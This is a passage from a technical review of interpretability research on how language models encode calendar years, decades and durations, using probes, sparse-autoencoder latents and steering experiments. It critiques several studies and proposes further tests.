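It is also unclear how much of the curve reflects dates rather than things that correlate with them. The method assumes that the date is independent of everything else in the text, which is false for songs. If disco songs cluster in the late seventies, the average hidden state for 1977 partly encodes disco, and so does the vector for steering towards 1977. That vector could move the answer towards 1977 just by making a title look more like a disco record.

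### How much word associations explain

A name such as "Blanche of Castile" suggests the Middle Ages to anyone who has read enough history, even if they don't know who she was. Barenholtz tested how well such word associations predict death years by rerunning Gurnee and Tegmark's analysis with static word vectors, averaging the vectors of the words in each name. With GloVe vectors, the probe reached an R squared of 0.50, compared with 0.78 for Llama-2-7B on the same people.

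Averaged word vectors don't identify which person a name refers to. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article a static vector based on the words around links to it and the articles it is linked with. For people with such a vector, Wikipedia2Vec reached an R squared of 0.80, against Llama's 0.82, although its median error was larger (109 years against 84). The comparison favors Wikipedia2Vec, since it starts with the person already identified and learned from the same encyclopedia that supplied the data. It may also have learned directly from years written near the links. Still, the result shows that fixed associations can support nearly the same R squared without a language model.

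The range of the data makes a high R squared easy to reach. Differences between centuries account for 99.6% of the variance in death years, and labelling each person with one of three eras (before 500, 500 to 1400 and after 1400) would give an R squared of 0.80, slightly more than Llama-2-7B achieved. Within a century, none of the word vectors or language models put people in order with a correlation above 0.12.

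Barenholtz concludes that Llama's advantage is mostly in sorting people into the right century. The low correlations are weaker evidence for this than they look, because a timeline with large errors would produce them too. Suppose the probe's predictions follow the true year, shrunk towards the average as in least squares, with errors unrelated to the year. If q is the share of the variance within centuries, here 0.004, the expected correlation within a century is

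r = √(R²q / (R²q + 1 − R²)).

The table compares this formula, which is not part of Barenholtz's analysis, with his results.

| Representation | R squared | Expected correlation within centuries | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| GloVe | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

A code that held only century labels would give a correlation of zero within each century. The observed values are consistent with a timeline of imprecise dates, for both the static vectors and the language models. When the median error is 95 years, the data can't show much about order within a century.

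Another of Barenholtz's tests is stronger evidence against the idea that Llama adds a finer timeline of its own. He removed from Llama's hidden states everything that a linear map could predict from the century of death. A new probe could still order people within a century, but only weakly, with a correlation of 0.13. The correlation fell to 0.03 when he also removed what the static vectors could predict, but stayed at 0.13 when he instead removed random directions with the same variance. Most of the weak ordering within centuries in Llama's hidden states is therefore also present in word associations.

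He also left out longer periods than Gurnee and Tegmark had. He divided the people into five equal groups by death year and predicted each group with a probe trained on the other four. Llama had an R squared of 0.19, while all the static vectors scored below zero, which is worse than guessing the average every time. The low scores came mostly from the first and last periods, where the probe had to extrapolate beyond its training data. For the three middle periods, Llama's median errors were between 97 and 133 years, compared with 101 on a random split. GloVe's were between 156 and 183, compared with 174. Static vectors can therefore date people from a missing two-century period about as accurately as people from periods in the training data, so the small drop in accuracy when Gurnee and Tegmark left out a century doesn't rule out word associations.

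These results weaken Gurnee and Tegmark's claim that accurate probes for death years are evidence of more than superficial statistics. They are much less relevant to songs, films and books, which Barenholtz didn't test. Those works span only 70 years, so knowing the era or century would barely help to date them, yet the probe on Llama-2-70b has a typical error of about 7 years, assuming the dates are evenly spread. Static vectors might also do well on these works, since the input includes the creator's name.

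Modell's steering and the time neuron interventions address a different objection, that the model might never use the information a probe finds. At least for works, Llama 2-7b uses some of this information when it states a release date. The interventions don't show whether it uses a date or a set of associations with the period. Barenholtz suggests testing items whose names imply the wrong date. Recent songs in an old style would also work, because their genre would imply an earlier decade than their release date.

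None of the three studies applied its probe to written years, so it is unknown whether "Bohemian Rhapsody" and "1975" share directions in the hidden-state space. Modell's vectors could be used to test this directly. If song titles and written years share directions, adding the vector for 1960 to the hidden state at "1987" in "She was born in 1987, so in 2000 she turned" should change the answer from 13 to 40.

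## Calendar years in sparse dictionaries: single years, decades and last digits

Unlike the probes for songs and historical figures, an SAE is trained without a list of dates. If its latents follow years or decades, the pattern must come from the hidden states, the tokenizer or the SAE's own training. Researchers have found such latents in both GPT-2 and Llama 3, but it is much harder to tell which source produced them.

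### Clusters of latents in GPT-2

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) searched for features that need more than one dimension by grouping latents that point in similar directions, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. This could work because when a dictionary tiles a circle with latents, neighbouring latents point in similar directions. With eight evenly spaced latents, neighbours are 45 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.71. With 24, the similarity is 0.97.

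Engels and colleagues sorted the roughly 25,000 latents of an SAE for layer 7 of the smallest GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters. For each cluster, they set all other latents to zero and rebuilt the hidden states, skipping tokens on which no latent in the cluster was active. They plotted the rebuilt states along their main directions of variation and inspected about 500 clusters by eye. Three clusters showed dates in order around a circle: one had the days of the week, one the months and one the years of the twentieth century.

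The first direction mostly reflected how strongly the latents were active, so the full shape is closer to a cone. The year circle appeared in the third and fourth directions. Unlike weekdays, years don't repeat, and the co-occurrence theory of Karkada and colleagues predicts that they form an open arch, which can look like most of a circle in a two-dimensional plot.

A circle in a plot could still be a combination of simpler features. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into two parts, a and b, that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude are an example of independent parts, and separate labels for breeds of dog are an example of parts that never occur together. For a two-dimensional set of points f, they measured

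S = the minimum over all rotations of I(a; b),

M = the largest possible share of points with |v·f + c| < 0.1 · √(mean of (v·f + c)²).

I(a; b) is the mutual information, which is zero if a gives no information about b. A high S therefore means that no rotation makes the parts independent. M comes from a search over v and c for the narrow band that contains the most points. A high M suggests that one part is usually inactive. The weekday plane had an S of 0.95 bits and an M of 0.48.

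The researchers averaged both measures over several planes per cluster and ranked the clusters by (1 − M) · S. Weekdays came 9th out of 1,000, years 15th and months 28th. Under a second ranking rule, months fell to 105th and years rose to 12th. The rank of the years cluster is therefore fairly stable, although the researchers had already picked out all three clusters by eye.

These tests are purely statistical, so they don't show that GPT-2 uses the clusters. Engels and colleagues had better evidence for weekdays in Mistral 7B. Changing the hidden state within the plane found by clustering shifted the model's answers nearly as much as changing it within a plane fitted to the task. They didn't run this experiment on calendar years.

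Their search in Mistral 7B found clusters for days and months but none for years. This is weak evidence that Mistral lacks a year cluster, because Mistral splits years such as 1987 into single digits and the researchers colored their plots by token, so a year cluster would have looked like a cluster of digits. They also used a different clustering method and an earlier layer.

### From 768 to 98,304 latents

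In 2024, other researchers compared GPT-2 dictionaries of several sizes, from 768 latents to 98,304. The smallest had one weekday latent, which was active on all seven days. The largest had ten weekday latents. Seven of them were each active on only one day, and the other three were active on every day. More recently, *CLT features sharpen the cyclical day of week manifold* found the weekday circle in a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma-2-2b, so the circle isn't specific to GPT-2's SAEs.

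The researchers recorded which years from 1950 to 2020 activated each latent. Only the largest dictionaries had more than a few latents for single years. Most latents covered a range of years or followed another pattern, such as activating at the start and end of decades.

GPT-2's tokenizer encodes each of these years as one token, so a decade pattern would have to come from the training text. The tokenizer never joins digits to letters, so "1980s" begins with the same token as the year 1980. A latent for the first years of decades might therefore activate on phrases such as "in the 1980s", where the word "the" already suggests a decade.

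The researchers then compared the directions of the year latents. The single-year latents showed little order when analysed alone. When the researchers added latents that each cover several years, the whole group lay in calendar order around the centre of a two-dimensional plot. Distance from the centre seemed to reflect how specific a latent was, with single recent years farthest out.

The angle also seemed to put latents unrelated to written years in chronological order. A latent for Saddam Hussein came first, followed by those for Barack Obama and Mitt Romney, and then Donald Trump's. This is relevant to whether "Bohemian Rhapsody" and "1975" share directions in the hidden-state space, because the directions of year latents should not put politicians in order if names and written years have nothing in common.

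The evidence for this timeline is informal, however. The plot showed only about 250 of the dictionary's 49,152 latents (0.5%), and the researchers labelled only some of those that a person could date. They did not report how strongly angle correlated with date. Some of the order was also wrong, with "medieval" and "fascism" at about the same point and "knight" much earlier. Word associations could produce much of the pattern, as they do for the death years of historical figures.

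The researchers could find the timeline only by starting from the year latents, because it matched neither a single latent nor a main direction of variation across the whole dictionary. An automatic clustering method recovered a group of single-year latents but missed weekdays and months. Engels and colleagues found all three groups with a different method, so a failure to find a cluster may reflect the method more than the model.

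### Why a larger dictionary splits a curve

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat the training of an SAE as a problem of dividing a fixed number of latents among features. The total loss is

Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of tokens on which feature i is present, nᵢ the number of latents devoted to it and Lᵢ the average loss when it is present. A simple feature that is either on or off needs one latent, and a second brings no benefit. A curve can keep benefiting from more latents, because each can then cover a shorter stretch. Michaud and colleagues showed this by training SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on points from a circle.

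To see what this implies for years, suppose the loss on the year curve falls as n^(−β). One more latent for years then saves about

p · β · n^(−(1+β)),

while a first latent for a simple feature with frequency q saves q(1 − λ), where λ is the sparsity cost of using it. In a small dictionary, many common features still have no latent, so another latent for years is a poor investment. In a large dictionary, the features without a latent are rare, and dividing the years more finely saves more. The balance between the two gives

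n ∝ (p/q)^(1/(1+β)).

With β = 1, for example, years get ten times as many latents once the remaining features are a hundred times rarer.

A latent that covers ten years can split into several latents for shorter ranges without any change in the model. This splitting can also use up a dictionary's latents. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because most of the remaining latents were used on a single common curve.

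As an exception to the theory, the trained SAEs stopped adding useful latents at about two per dimension, or four for a circle in a plane, when a feature also varied in strength. GPT-2's year cluster varies in strength, since Engels and colleagues found that it forms a cone. If the same limit applied, the year latents should have stopped splitting early, but the largest GPT-2 dictionaries had many single-year latents.

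One possible reason is that GPT-2's hidden states for years may gather around separate points, because each year is a separate token, rather than form a continuous curve. A latent for 1987 would then represent a simple on-or-off feature, and it would appear in the dictionary after more common features had their own latents. Weekdays would split into separate latents earlier because each weekday is probably more common in text than most single years.

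Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs use too many latents to represent curves. Dense tiling would require latents to have close neighbours in direction, but few latents did in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. In some of these dictionaries, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the one dictionary the team checked, these neighbours were never active, and many of the active latents responded to single digits or letters. Perhaps the SAE had begun to tile a curve of digits and some of the latents then became inactive, but the researchers have no firm explanation.

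### Last digits and decades in Llama 3

Bhalla and colleagues looked for tiling in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained 25 SAEs of five types on layer 19, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents each, and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance in the hidden states. The types differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents. They tested calendar years with 199 prompts of the form "The date is [year]".

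Plots of each SAE's ten most important latents against the year showed that most SAEs had some latents that were active on years with the same last digit and others that carried information about the decade. The activations rose and fell smoothly, and neighbouring latents overlapped.

The year 1987 could then activate one latent for the eighties and one for the final 7:

x̂(1987) = c + a · d(1980s) + b · d(7),

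where the two d's are the latents' directions, a and b their activations and c a constant. Ten decade latents and ten digit latents can cover a century, while single-year latents would require a hundred. The cost is that each year activates two latents instead of one. A large dictionary may save on sparsity by giving 1987 its own latent, as some of the GPT-2 dictionaries did.

If the latents are always equally active and their directions are at right angles and of unit length, this code has unusual distances.

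| Pair | Latent in common | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 and 1988 | 1980s | 1.41 |
| 1987 and 1977 | final 7 | 1.41 |
| 1989 and 1990 | none | 2.00 |
| 1987 and 1942 | none | 2.00 |

In this code, 1989 is as far from 1990 as 1987 is from 1942. It would produce true decade blocks and equally strong links between years that share a last digit. The overlap between Llama's latents softens the boundaries. If the latent for the eighties is still weakly active for 1990, then 1989 and 1990 move closer together. Bhalla and colleagues don't report how sharply the decade latents change at the turn of a decade, so we can't tell from their plots whether these are real blocks or smooth tiles about ten years wide.

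Researchers could also test without a dictionary whether a model encodes a year as a decade plus a last digit. If it does, moving from 1986 to 1987 should change the hidden state in the same way as moving from 1976 to 1977, because both steps replace a final 6 with a final 7. If each year has its own associations, the two changes should differ.

This code is reducible by the definition that Engels and colleagues use. If all hundred years are equally common, the decade gives no information about the last digit, so the two parts are independent. The test for independence suggests that GPT-2's year cluster isn't simply a sum of decade and digit. But the test examined only two directions at a time, and a separate digit code could lie outside those planes or outside the cluster.

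### Capture, shattering and dilution

To capture a curve that lies in a space of k dimensions, a dictionary needs only about k latents. Bhalla and colleagues divide tiling into two forms:

- In shattering, many latents divide the curve among themselves, and few are active at the same point.
- In dilution, many latents overlap, so each point activates a different group and several latents cover the same stretch.

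To measure how well SAEs capture each curve, Bhalla and colleagues rebuilt it from a growing number of latents, starting with the most useful ones. Averaged over all the curves and SAE types, the fit kept improving well beyond k latents. They conclude that current SAEs mostly dilute curves. The practical lesson in Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* is that no single latent covers a whole curve, but a group of them can reconstruct it.

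The formal definition depends on which latents tend to be active together. Bhalla and colleagues record each latent as sᵢ = 1 if it is active and −1 if it isn't, and fit an Ising model, which physicists first used for magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ).

The value hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. After allowing for all the other latents, the coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j tend to be active together, and negative if one tends to be inactive when the other is active. For a group of latents, ρ is the average sign of the couplings. Capture requires about k latents and a ρ close to 1, and shattering requires many latents and a ρ close to −1. A large group with a ρ near zero counts as dilution.

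By this definition, even the tidy code for 1987 is diluted. Its ten decade latents exclude one another, as do its ten digit latents, which gives 90 negative pairs. If each of the 100 pairs of a decade and a digit has a positive coupling, then

ρ = (100 − 90) / 190 ≈ 0.05.

Bhalla and colleagues describe dilution as a regime without any coherent organizing principle. This description is too strong for years, because a code with a simple rule can also meet the definition of dilution.

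### Grouping latents by when they are active

The couplings also help identify which latents belong together. If the directions for the eighties and the final 7 are at right angles, clustering by direction would separate them. But both latents are active on 1987 and inactive on most other text, so a measure of joint activity can connect them. Latents for the eighties and the forties are linked differently, because a year that activates one doesn't activate the other.

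This method needs ordinary text as well as years. The eighties latent and the final-7 latent are each active on ten of the hundred years in a century. Both are active on one of those years, which is the rate expected if they were independent. The method can detect their connection only when the data also include non-year tokens, on which both are inactive.

Bhalla and colleagues took the three most important latents for each of three concepts (colors, days and temperatures) and compared five measures on them. The Ising couplings and the probability that one latent is active when another is separated the three groups most clearly. Similarity of direction and the correlation between activation strengths did not recover the groups.

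The test put direction similarity at a disadvantage, however. Three latents spread evenly around a weekday circle are 120 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of −0.5, so they look unrelated or even opposed. Engels and colleagues clustered the entire dictionary, so the latents in between can connect distant parts of the circle. Their success with weekdays in GPT-2 and Mistral is therefore compatible with the failure in Llama. The comparison of the five measures did not include years, and neither did the groups that Bhalla and colleagues report from a search without labels, so it is unknown whether grouping latents by joint activity would put decade and last-digit latents together.

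### What the tokenizer could supply

The most interesting year latents in Llama 3 match almost exactly how its tokenizer splits years. The table compares the models in which researchers looked for year latents.

| Model | Tokens for 1987 | Hidden states examined | Year latents found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1987 | any token that activates the latents | an ordered cluster; ranges, single years, starts and ends of decades |
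| Mistral 7B | single digits | any token that activates the latents | none |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 198 · 7 | last token only | last digits and decades |

Bhalla and colleagues took the hidden state only at the last token, which is the 7 when 1987 is split into 198 and 7. Some latents could therefore appear to track years without representing them. A latent that activates every ten years could just be detecting the 7, and if an attention head copies 198 from the previous position, a latent that responds to the copy would look like a decade latent.

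The agreement among five types of SAE makes it less likely that the pattern comes from one training method. But all five learned from the same model and the same tokens, so their agreement doesn't remove this problem. In a separate comparison, Bhalla and colleagues found that individual latents matched poorly across SAEs, while the activations on a given curve matched well. In the case of years, the tokenizer could be one reason for such a match.

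Interventions also haven't settled whether the model uses the decade or the last digit. In their steering set-up for calendar years, Bhalla and colleagues tracked the probabilities of the tokens 17 to 21, which could show a change of century at most. Llama 3 also normally begins a year with a three-digit token, such as 198.

Two independent studies provide evidence that models learn last digits without help from the tokenizer. Levy and Geva recovered the digits of numbers that Llama 3 reads as single tokens, and Gould and colleagues found last-digit latents for small integers in Pythia. The last-digit latents in Llama may therefore be general number features, which the separate 7 token makes easier to activate. If so, they are unlikely to belong to a family of features reserved for years.

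The case for decade latents is weaker because it depends more on GPT-2. GPT-2's latents that follow the start and end of decades are the best remaining evidence that a model marks decades as units, but the 2024 comparison did not report how many there were. If boundaries fell at random, a latent covering ten consecutive years would begin with a year ending in 0 one time in ten. A much higher share, across dictionaries of different sizes, would be good evidence for decade blocks. Without such a count, the latents for ranges of years are equally compatible with a smooth curve. The same was true of the rotated decade functions for songs and films.

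Other years would make a cleaner test in both models. Llama 3 encodes the year 987 as one token, so prompts about the tenth century could show whether the decade and last-digit latents stay active when the tokenizer doesn't separate the digits. GPT-2 could be tested on the 2250s. According to *Integer tokenization is now much less insane* (2024), it splits 2250 into 22 and 50 but 2251 into 225 and 1. If a latent were active on every year from 2250 to 2259 but not on 2249 or 2260, a shared first token could not explain its boundaries.

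## Durations and ages

A calendar year is a single number, but a duration is usually a number and a unit, and a model has to combine the two to compute the duration's length. For example, "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" are the same length of time, and "2 hours" is 60 times as long as "2 minutes" even though both contain the numeral 2.

| Pair | Same numeral | Same unit | Ratio of lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
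| 120 seconds and 2 minutes | no | no | 1 |
| 2 minutes and 3 minutes | no | yes | 1.5 |
| 2 minutes and 2 hours | yes | no | 60 |

A feature family for durations should match the last column. If a model only stores the numeral and the unit separately, its features would match the two middle columns instead. Models space plain integers roughly logarithmically, so a logarithmic pattern in durations could come from the numerals alone.

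### Comparing shapes

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, introduced a method for testing which of several proposed shapes best fits a set of hidden states. Supervised multidimensional scaling (SMDS) works in four steps:

1. The proposed shape gives an ideal distance d(i, j) between every two examples. For durations y, this is |yᵢ − yⱼ| on a line and |log yᵢ − log yⱼ| on a logarithmic line. For separate clusters, it is 0 if the durations are equal and 1 if they differ.
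2. Classical multidimensional scaling turns these distances into points, here in three dimensions.
3. Ridge regression finds the matrix W that best maps the hidden states x onto those points.
4. On examples left out of the fit, the method calculates the stress,

S = Σ(‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − d(i, j))² / Σ d(i, j)².

Lower stress S means a better fit. Tiblias and colleagues report −log S, so higher scores are better. SMDS is essentially a linear probe whose target is a shape instead of a single value. It can only compare shapes that someone proposes, in this case seven: a line, a semicircle, logarithmic versions of both, two kinds of circle, and clusters.

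In their duration task, each prompt describes three people. For example, George starts an internship on 13 December that runs for 14 days, and Laura starts one on 3 December that runs for 1 week. The model has to name the person whose internship ends first. The durations come from a fixed set that ranges from 1 day to 4 years, in days, weeks, months and years. The table gives the scores for four of the shapes.

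| Model (instruction-tuned) | Logarithmic line | Logarithmic semicircle | Line | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.71 | 1.80 | 1.63 | 1.11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.94 | 2.35 | 1.87 | 1.16 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.72 | 2.30 | 1.99 | 1.15 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.27 | 2.39 | 1.87 | 1.19 |

The logarithmic line also ranked first in the non-instruction-tuned versions of the three smaller models. With shuffled labels, its score fell to about 0.5. Tiblias and colleagues found that the steps from days to weeks, weeks to months and months to years were roughly equal, which they interpret as logarithmic compression of time. They caution that the durations in their dataset are logarithmically spaced, so the compression could be an artifact.

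### An ordered list of units

Equal steps between units could also mean that the model has an ordered list: day, week, month, year. This was not one of the seven shapes. The following calculations, which are not in the paper, use 30-day months, 365-day years and natural logarithms.

| Step | Ratio | Gap on a logarithmic line | Gap on an evenly spaced list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day to 1 week | 7.0 | 1.95 | 1.97 |
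| 1 week to 1 month | 4.3 | 1.46 | 1.97 |
| 1 month to 1 year | 12.2 | 2.50 | 1.97 |

On a logarithmic line, the gap between a month and a year is 1.7 times the gap between a week and a month, so "roughly uniform spacing", taken literally, fits the list better. But SMDS could hardly distinguish even spacing from logarithmic spacing. Four evenly spaced points would have a stress of only about 0.01 when compared with the logarithmic line, which gives a score of about 4.6, higher than any in the table of results.

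However, the hidden states must contain information about the number as well as the unit. Across all the durations, the unit's place in the list accounts for 79% of the variance in log duration, so a hidden state that contained only the unit would score about 1.6 on the logarithmic line, but the measured scores are much higher.

That doesn't mean the model has combined the number with the unit. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so for 3 weeks,

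log 21 = log 3 + log 7.

The matrix W produces weighted sums of the hidden state's coordinates. If the hidden state has one direction for the number 3 and another for weeks, W can add log 3 and log 7, which places 3 weeks next to 21 days. An evenly spaced line would require multiplying 3 by 7, which a weighted sum of separate directions can't do in general. The logarithmic line should therefore fit better than the evenly spaced one even in a model that only stores the number and the unit and never combines them.

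Holding out examples doesn't solve this problem, because the same few dozen expressions appear in the training and test data. A stricter test would hold out a whole category, such as all durations in weeks. A more direct test would compare the hidden states of the seven pairs in the dataset that are equal or nearly so, such as 7 days and 1 week, or 12 months and 1 year. If the model has a common scale for time, the hidden states in each pair should be close together even without a fitted map.

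The models also showed little sign of using the durations well. Llama-3.1-70B answered 62% of the questions correctly, but the three smallest models scored between 26% and 32%, no better than picking one of the three names at random, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 9%. Tiblias and colleagues kept only hidden states from correct answers, but at these rates a correct answer is weak evidence that the model compared anything. Accuracy fell when they added noise to the directions SMDS found, but they ran this experiment on dates and times of day, not durations.

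They also fitted a flat surface with the start date along one axis and the duration along the other. For Llama-3.2-3B, the score was 2.17, compared with 0.47 for shuffled labels. The answer to the question depends on the end date, which is the start date plus the duration. An internship of 14 days from 3 December ends on the same day as one of 7 days from 10 December, but the surface places the two far apart. The fit is therefore evidence that the model encodes both the start date and the duration, but not that it has added them.

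### Equal durations in different units

Cacioli compared equal durations directly as part of his study of Weber's law. This law of psychology holds that the smallest noticeable difference between two magnitudes is proportional to their size. In addition to plain numbers, he tested 19 durations from 1 second to 1 year, written in a mixture of units. As with the numbers, he measured the distance between the hidden states of every two durations s and t. He then fitted three formulas to the distances:

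linear: a + b|s − t|,

logarithmic: a + b|log s − log t|,

power law: a + b|s^β − t^β|.

The power law is linear when β is 1 and approaches the logarithmic formula as β approaches zero. In both Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the logarithmic formula fit better than the linear one at all 16 layers in the main test. But the linear formula is easy to beat over this range, because a linear scale from 1 second to 1 year puts every duration up to a day in the first 0.3%.

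The power law was more competitive, fitting best at 9 of the 16 layers in Llama and 4 in Mistral. An ordered list of units could also produce this result. If the seven units from the second to the year were evenly spaced, their positions would correlate at 0.983 with the logarithms of their lengths, but at 0.996 with the lengths raised to the power 0.05. This calculation is not Cacioli's, and it is only suggestive because his durations varied in number as well as unit.

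Equal durations in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes, had less similar hidden states than different durations in the same unit, which is evidence against a common scale across units. Cacioli concludes that the geometry depends on how a duration is expressed.

His choice of token may exaggerate this. For expressions of more than one token, he took the hidden state at the last token, which is the unit in "2 minutes". Two durations in minutes therefore share the token at which he compared them, while 120 seconds and 2 minutes do not. He had planned to repeat the measurement at the end of the sentence, which could have avoided the problem, but did not.

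The models also failed to compare durations in their answers. Given 900 pairs, Llama chose the longer duration 47.9% of the time and Mistral 47.1%, where guessing would give 50%. Mistral's failure is hard to interpret because it also scored 50.0% on plain numerals. Llama's failure is more informative because it got 99.9% of the comparisons between plain numerals right, and 78.5% of those between expressions in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight".

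It remains unclear whether Llama can't compare durations or can't convert units. Cacioli's registered plan was to switch to a single unit if similarity across units was too low. Similarity was too low, but he acknowledges in an appendix that he never ran the single-unit test. He argues that the format didn't matter because the models answered at chance level. That reasoning is circular, because he tested them only with mixed units, and those answers can't show how a model would compare 90 seconds with 120 seconds. In the main text, he concedes that unit conversion may explain the failure. His interventions covered only plain numbers, so they don't show whether the models use the logarithmic arrangement of durations.

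A test that gave every duration in a single unit, such as seconds, would not show that the model represents time, because the model could choose the longer duration by comparing the numerals.

### Ages and steering along a curve

Ages illustrate this limitation because people usually give them in years. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "Alice is 7, Bob is 5 years older. How old is Bob?" They averaged the hidden states at layer 28 for each answer from 10 to 100 and fitted a smooth curve through the averages in order of age. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities.

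They then moved the hidden state from the average for one age, h₀, to the average for another, h₁. They compared a straight path with one along the curve:

straight: h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁,

curved: h(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁).

Here t runs from 0 to 1, u₀ and u₁ are the positions of the two ages along the curve, and s(u) is the point on the curve at position u.

The most likely answer moved through the intermediate ages in order on the curved path, but jumped between ages that aren't neighbours on the straight path. The total deviation of the output probabilities from the model's normal ones was 5.21 along the curved path and 13.49 along the straight one.

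Some of this advantage comes from how the team built the curve. It passes near the average hidden state for every age, so following it should produce each age in turn even if the model stored ages as unrelated labels. The comparison of distances has the same problem. Distances along the curve of hidden states had a correlation of 0.999 with distances along the curve of outputs, compared with 0.36 for straight-line distances. But the correlation along the curves would be close to 1 even if all the ages were equally far from one another in both spaces, because each additional year would still add a step of constant length along each curve.

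An experiment in the opposite direction provides stronger evidence. Wurgaft and colleagues started from a normal sequence of output probabilities and searched for hidden states that would reproduce it. For ages, the resulting path matched the curve with an R squared of 0.47, compared with 0.24 for a straight path. This was the weakest match of the four tasks; the R squared for weekdays, months and letters was between 0.75 and 0.78.

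The curve may not be specific to age. The answers are plain numerals, and the experiment did not include the same sums without people or years. Llama-3.1-8B adds months and hours with the features it uses for ordinary addition, so it may well add ages in the same way. Moving the hidden state for Bob's age into the prompt "7 + 5 =" would test this.

### Timers that the text never states

Elapsed time can also matter when the text contains no numerals or units. In *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026) tested whether models keep track of two timers at once, one counting the sentences since the last change of language and the other counting those since the last change of topic. They generated documents of 48 short sentences that switched between English and German every three sentences and between two topics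 every four.

In each of ten models, a linear probe on the middle layer's hidden state at the end of a sentence could tell whether the language had changed zero, one or two sentences ago, with an accuracy of 84% to 96% depending on the model. For changes of topic, accuracy was only 40% to 53%, still above the 33.3% expected by chance.

To see whether the timers share features, the researchers averaged the hidden states for each value of a timer. With three values, the averages define a plane. They removed that plane from each hidden state h,

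h′ = (I − P)h,

where P projects onto the plane, and trained a new probe on what was left. Removing the language timer's own plane eliminated 84% of the probe's advantage over chance, while removing the topic timer's plane eliminated only 1.6%. For the topic timer, the figures were 57% and 2.8%.

Three averages can't span more than two dimensions, so Zhang and Marin-Llobet also tested longer timers in four of the models. They measured the correlation between predicted and true values, and removed as many dimensions as needed to explain 90% of the variance in the averages.

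| Timer values | Correlation | Dimensions | Loss when removing own directions | Loss when removing the other timer's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.91 | 1.75 | 84.9% | 0.15% |
| 6 | 0.89 | 2.50 | 75.3% | 0.44% |
| 11 | 0.87 | 3.25 | 79.9% | 2.05% |
| 21 | 0.87 | 3.48 | 79.8% | 2.96% |
| 51 | 0.86 | 3.98 | 84.6% | 4.86% |

About four dimensions are enough for 51 values, so the models don't use a separate direction for each count. The low dimension is much more consistent with a smooth curve. The losses in the last column grow with timer length, which means longer timers are less cleanly separated.

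The two timers are still partly related. The closest directions in their planes were 54 degrees apart on average, compared with 80 degrees for unrelated planes. In a separate experiment with six kinds of events, including changes of speaker and punctuation, a single shared plane recovered 78.5% of the signal found by fitting a plane to each kind separately. This is the best evidence in any of these studies for a general feature of elapsed time, since it doesn't depend on numerals or unit words. But the elapsed time here is a count of sentences, and nobody has tested whether it shares directions with written durations such as "three days".

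It is also unclear whether the models use these planes. Moving a hidden state from one timer value to another changed the probe's answer as intended in 94.2% of cases. The models' preference for the next sentence's language depended on the schedule, which shows that they anticipate language switches. But moving the language timer from one to two affected this preference no more consistently than an equally large move of the topic timer.

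### Latents labelled for time spans

If a model has features for durations, a sparse dictionary might contain latents for them. Neuronpedia, a public database of dictionary latents, lists two candidates in the smallest version of GPT-2. The table gives their labels and some of the tokens whose scores they raise most.

| Latent | Automatic labels | Tokens it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, 22457 | "mentions of time spans or durations"; "references to time durations, specifically related to years and months" | ago, apiece, increments, olds, intervals |
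| Layer 9, 16655 | "time durations mentioned in years"; "references to periods of time and durations" | weeks, months, hundred, decades, years, days, thirds, dozen |

Two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, wrote the labels, and Neuronpedia lists no test of them. The favored tokens suggest that both latents have a broader role than the labels describe. "Weeks", "hundred", "thirds" and "dozen" can all follow a number, as in "three weeks", "three hundred" or "two thirds". The latent in layer 9 may therefore prepare the model for whatever comes after a number, which is often a unit of time.

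The latent in layer 7 seems to help predict the word that follows a number and a unit, such as "ago" in "five years ago", "olds" in "five-year-olds" or "intervals" in "ten-minute intervals". But "apiece" follows amounts that have nothing to do with time, as in "five dollars apiece". Comparing the latents' activations on "five years", "five dollars" and "five dozen" would show whether either latent is specific to durations.

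### Whether durations form a family

No one has yet shown that language models have a feature family for durations. Showing this would require a feature that tracks the length of time itself, regardless of the numeral and unit, and that changes the model's answers accordingly. Until someone finds such a feature, the simpler explanation is that models represent the numeral with general number features and the unit as a separate word. Larger models may combine the two when a question requires it, since Llama-3.1-70B did much better than chance on the internship questions.

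An intervention could distinguish between these explanations. Suppose a model completes "The film started at noon and ran for 120 minutes, so it ended at" with 2 p.m. If the model has a common scale for durations, a small set of directions should control the film's length. Copying the values along those directions from a prompt with "2 hours" should leave the answer unchanged, and copying them from one with "3 hours" should change it to 3 p.m. If the model keeps the numeral and the unit apart, copying only the numeral from the "3 hours" prompt should change the answer to 12:03 p.m., as if the film ran for 3 minutes.

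## The same digits as quantity, label or text

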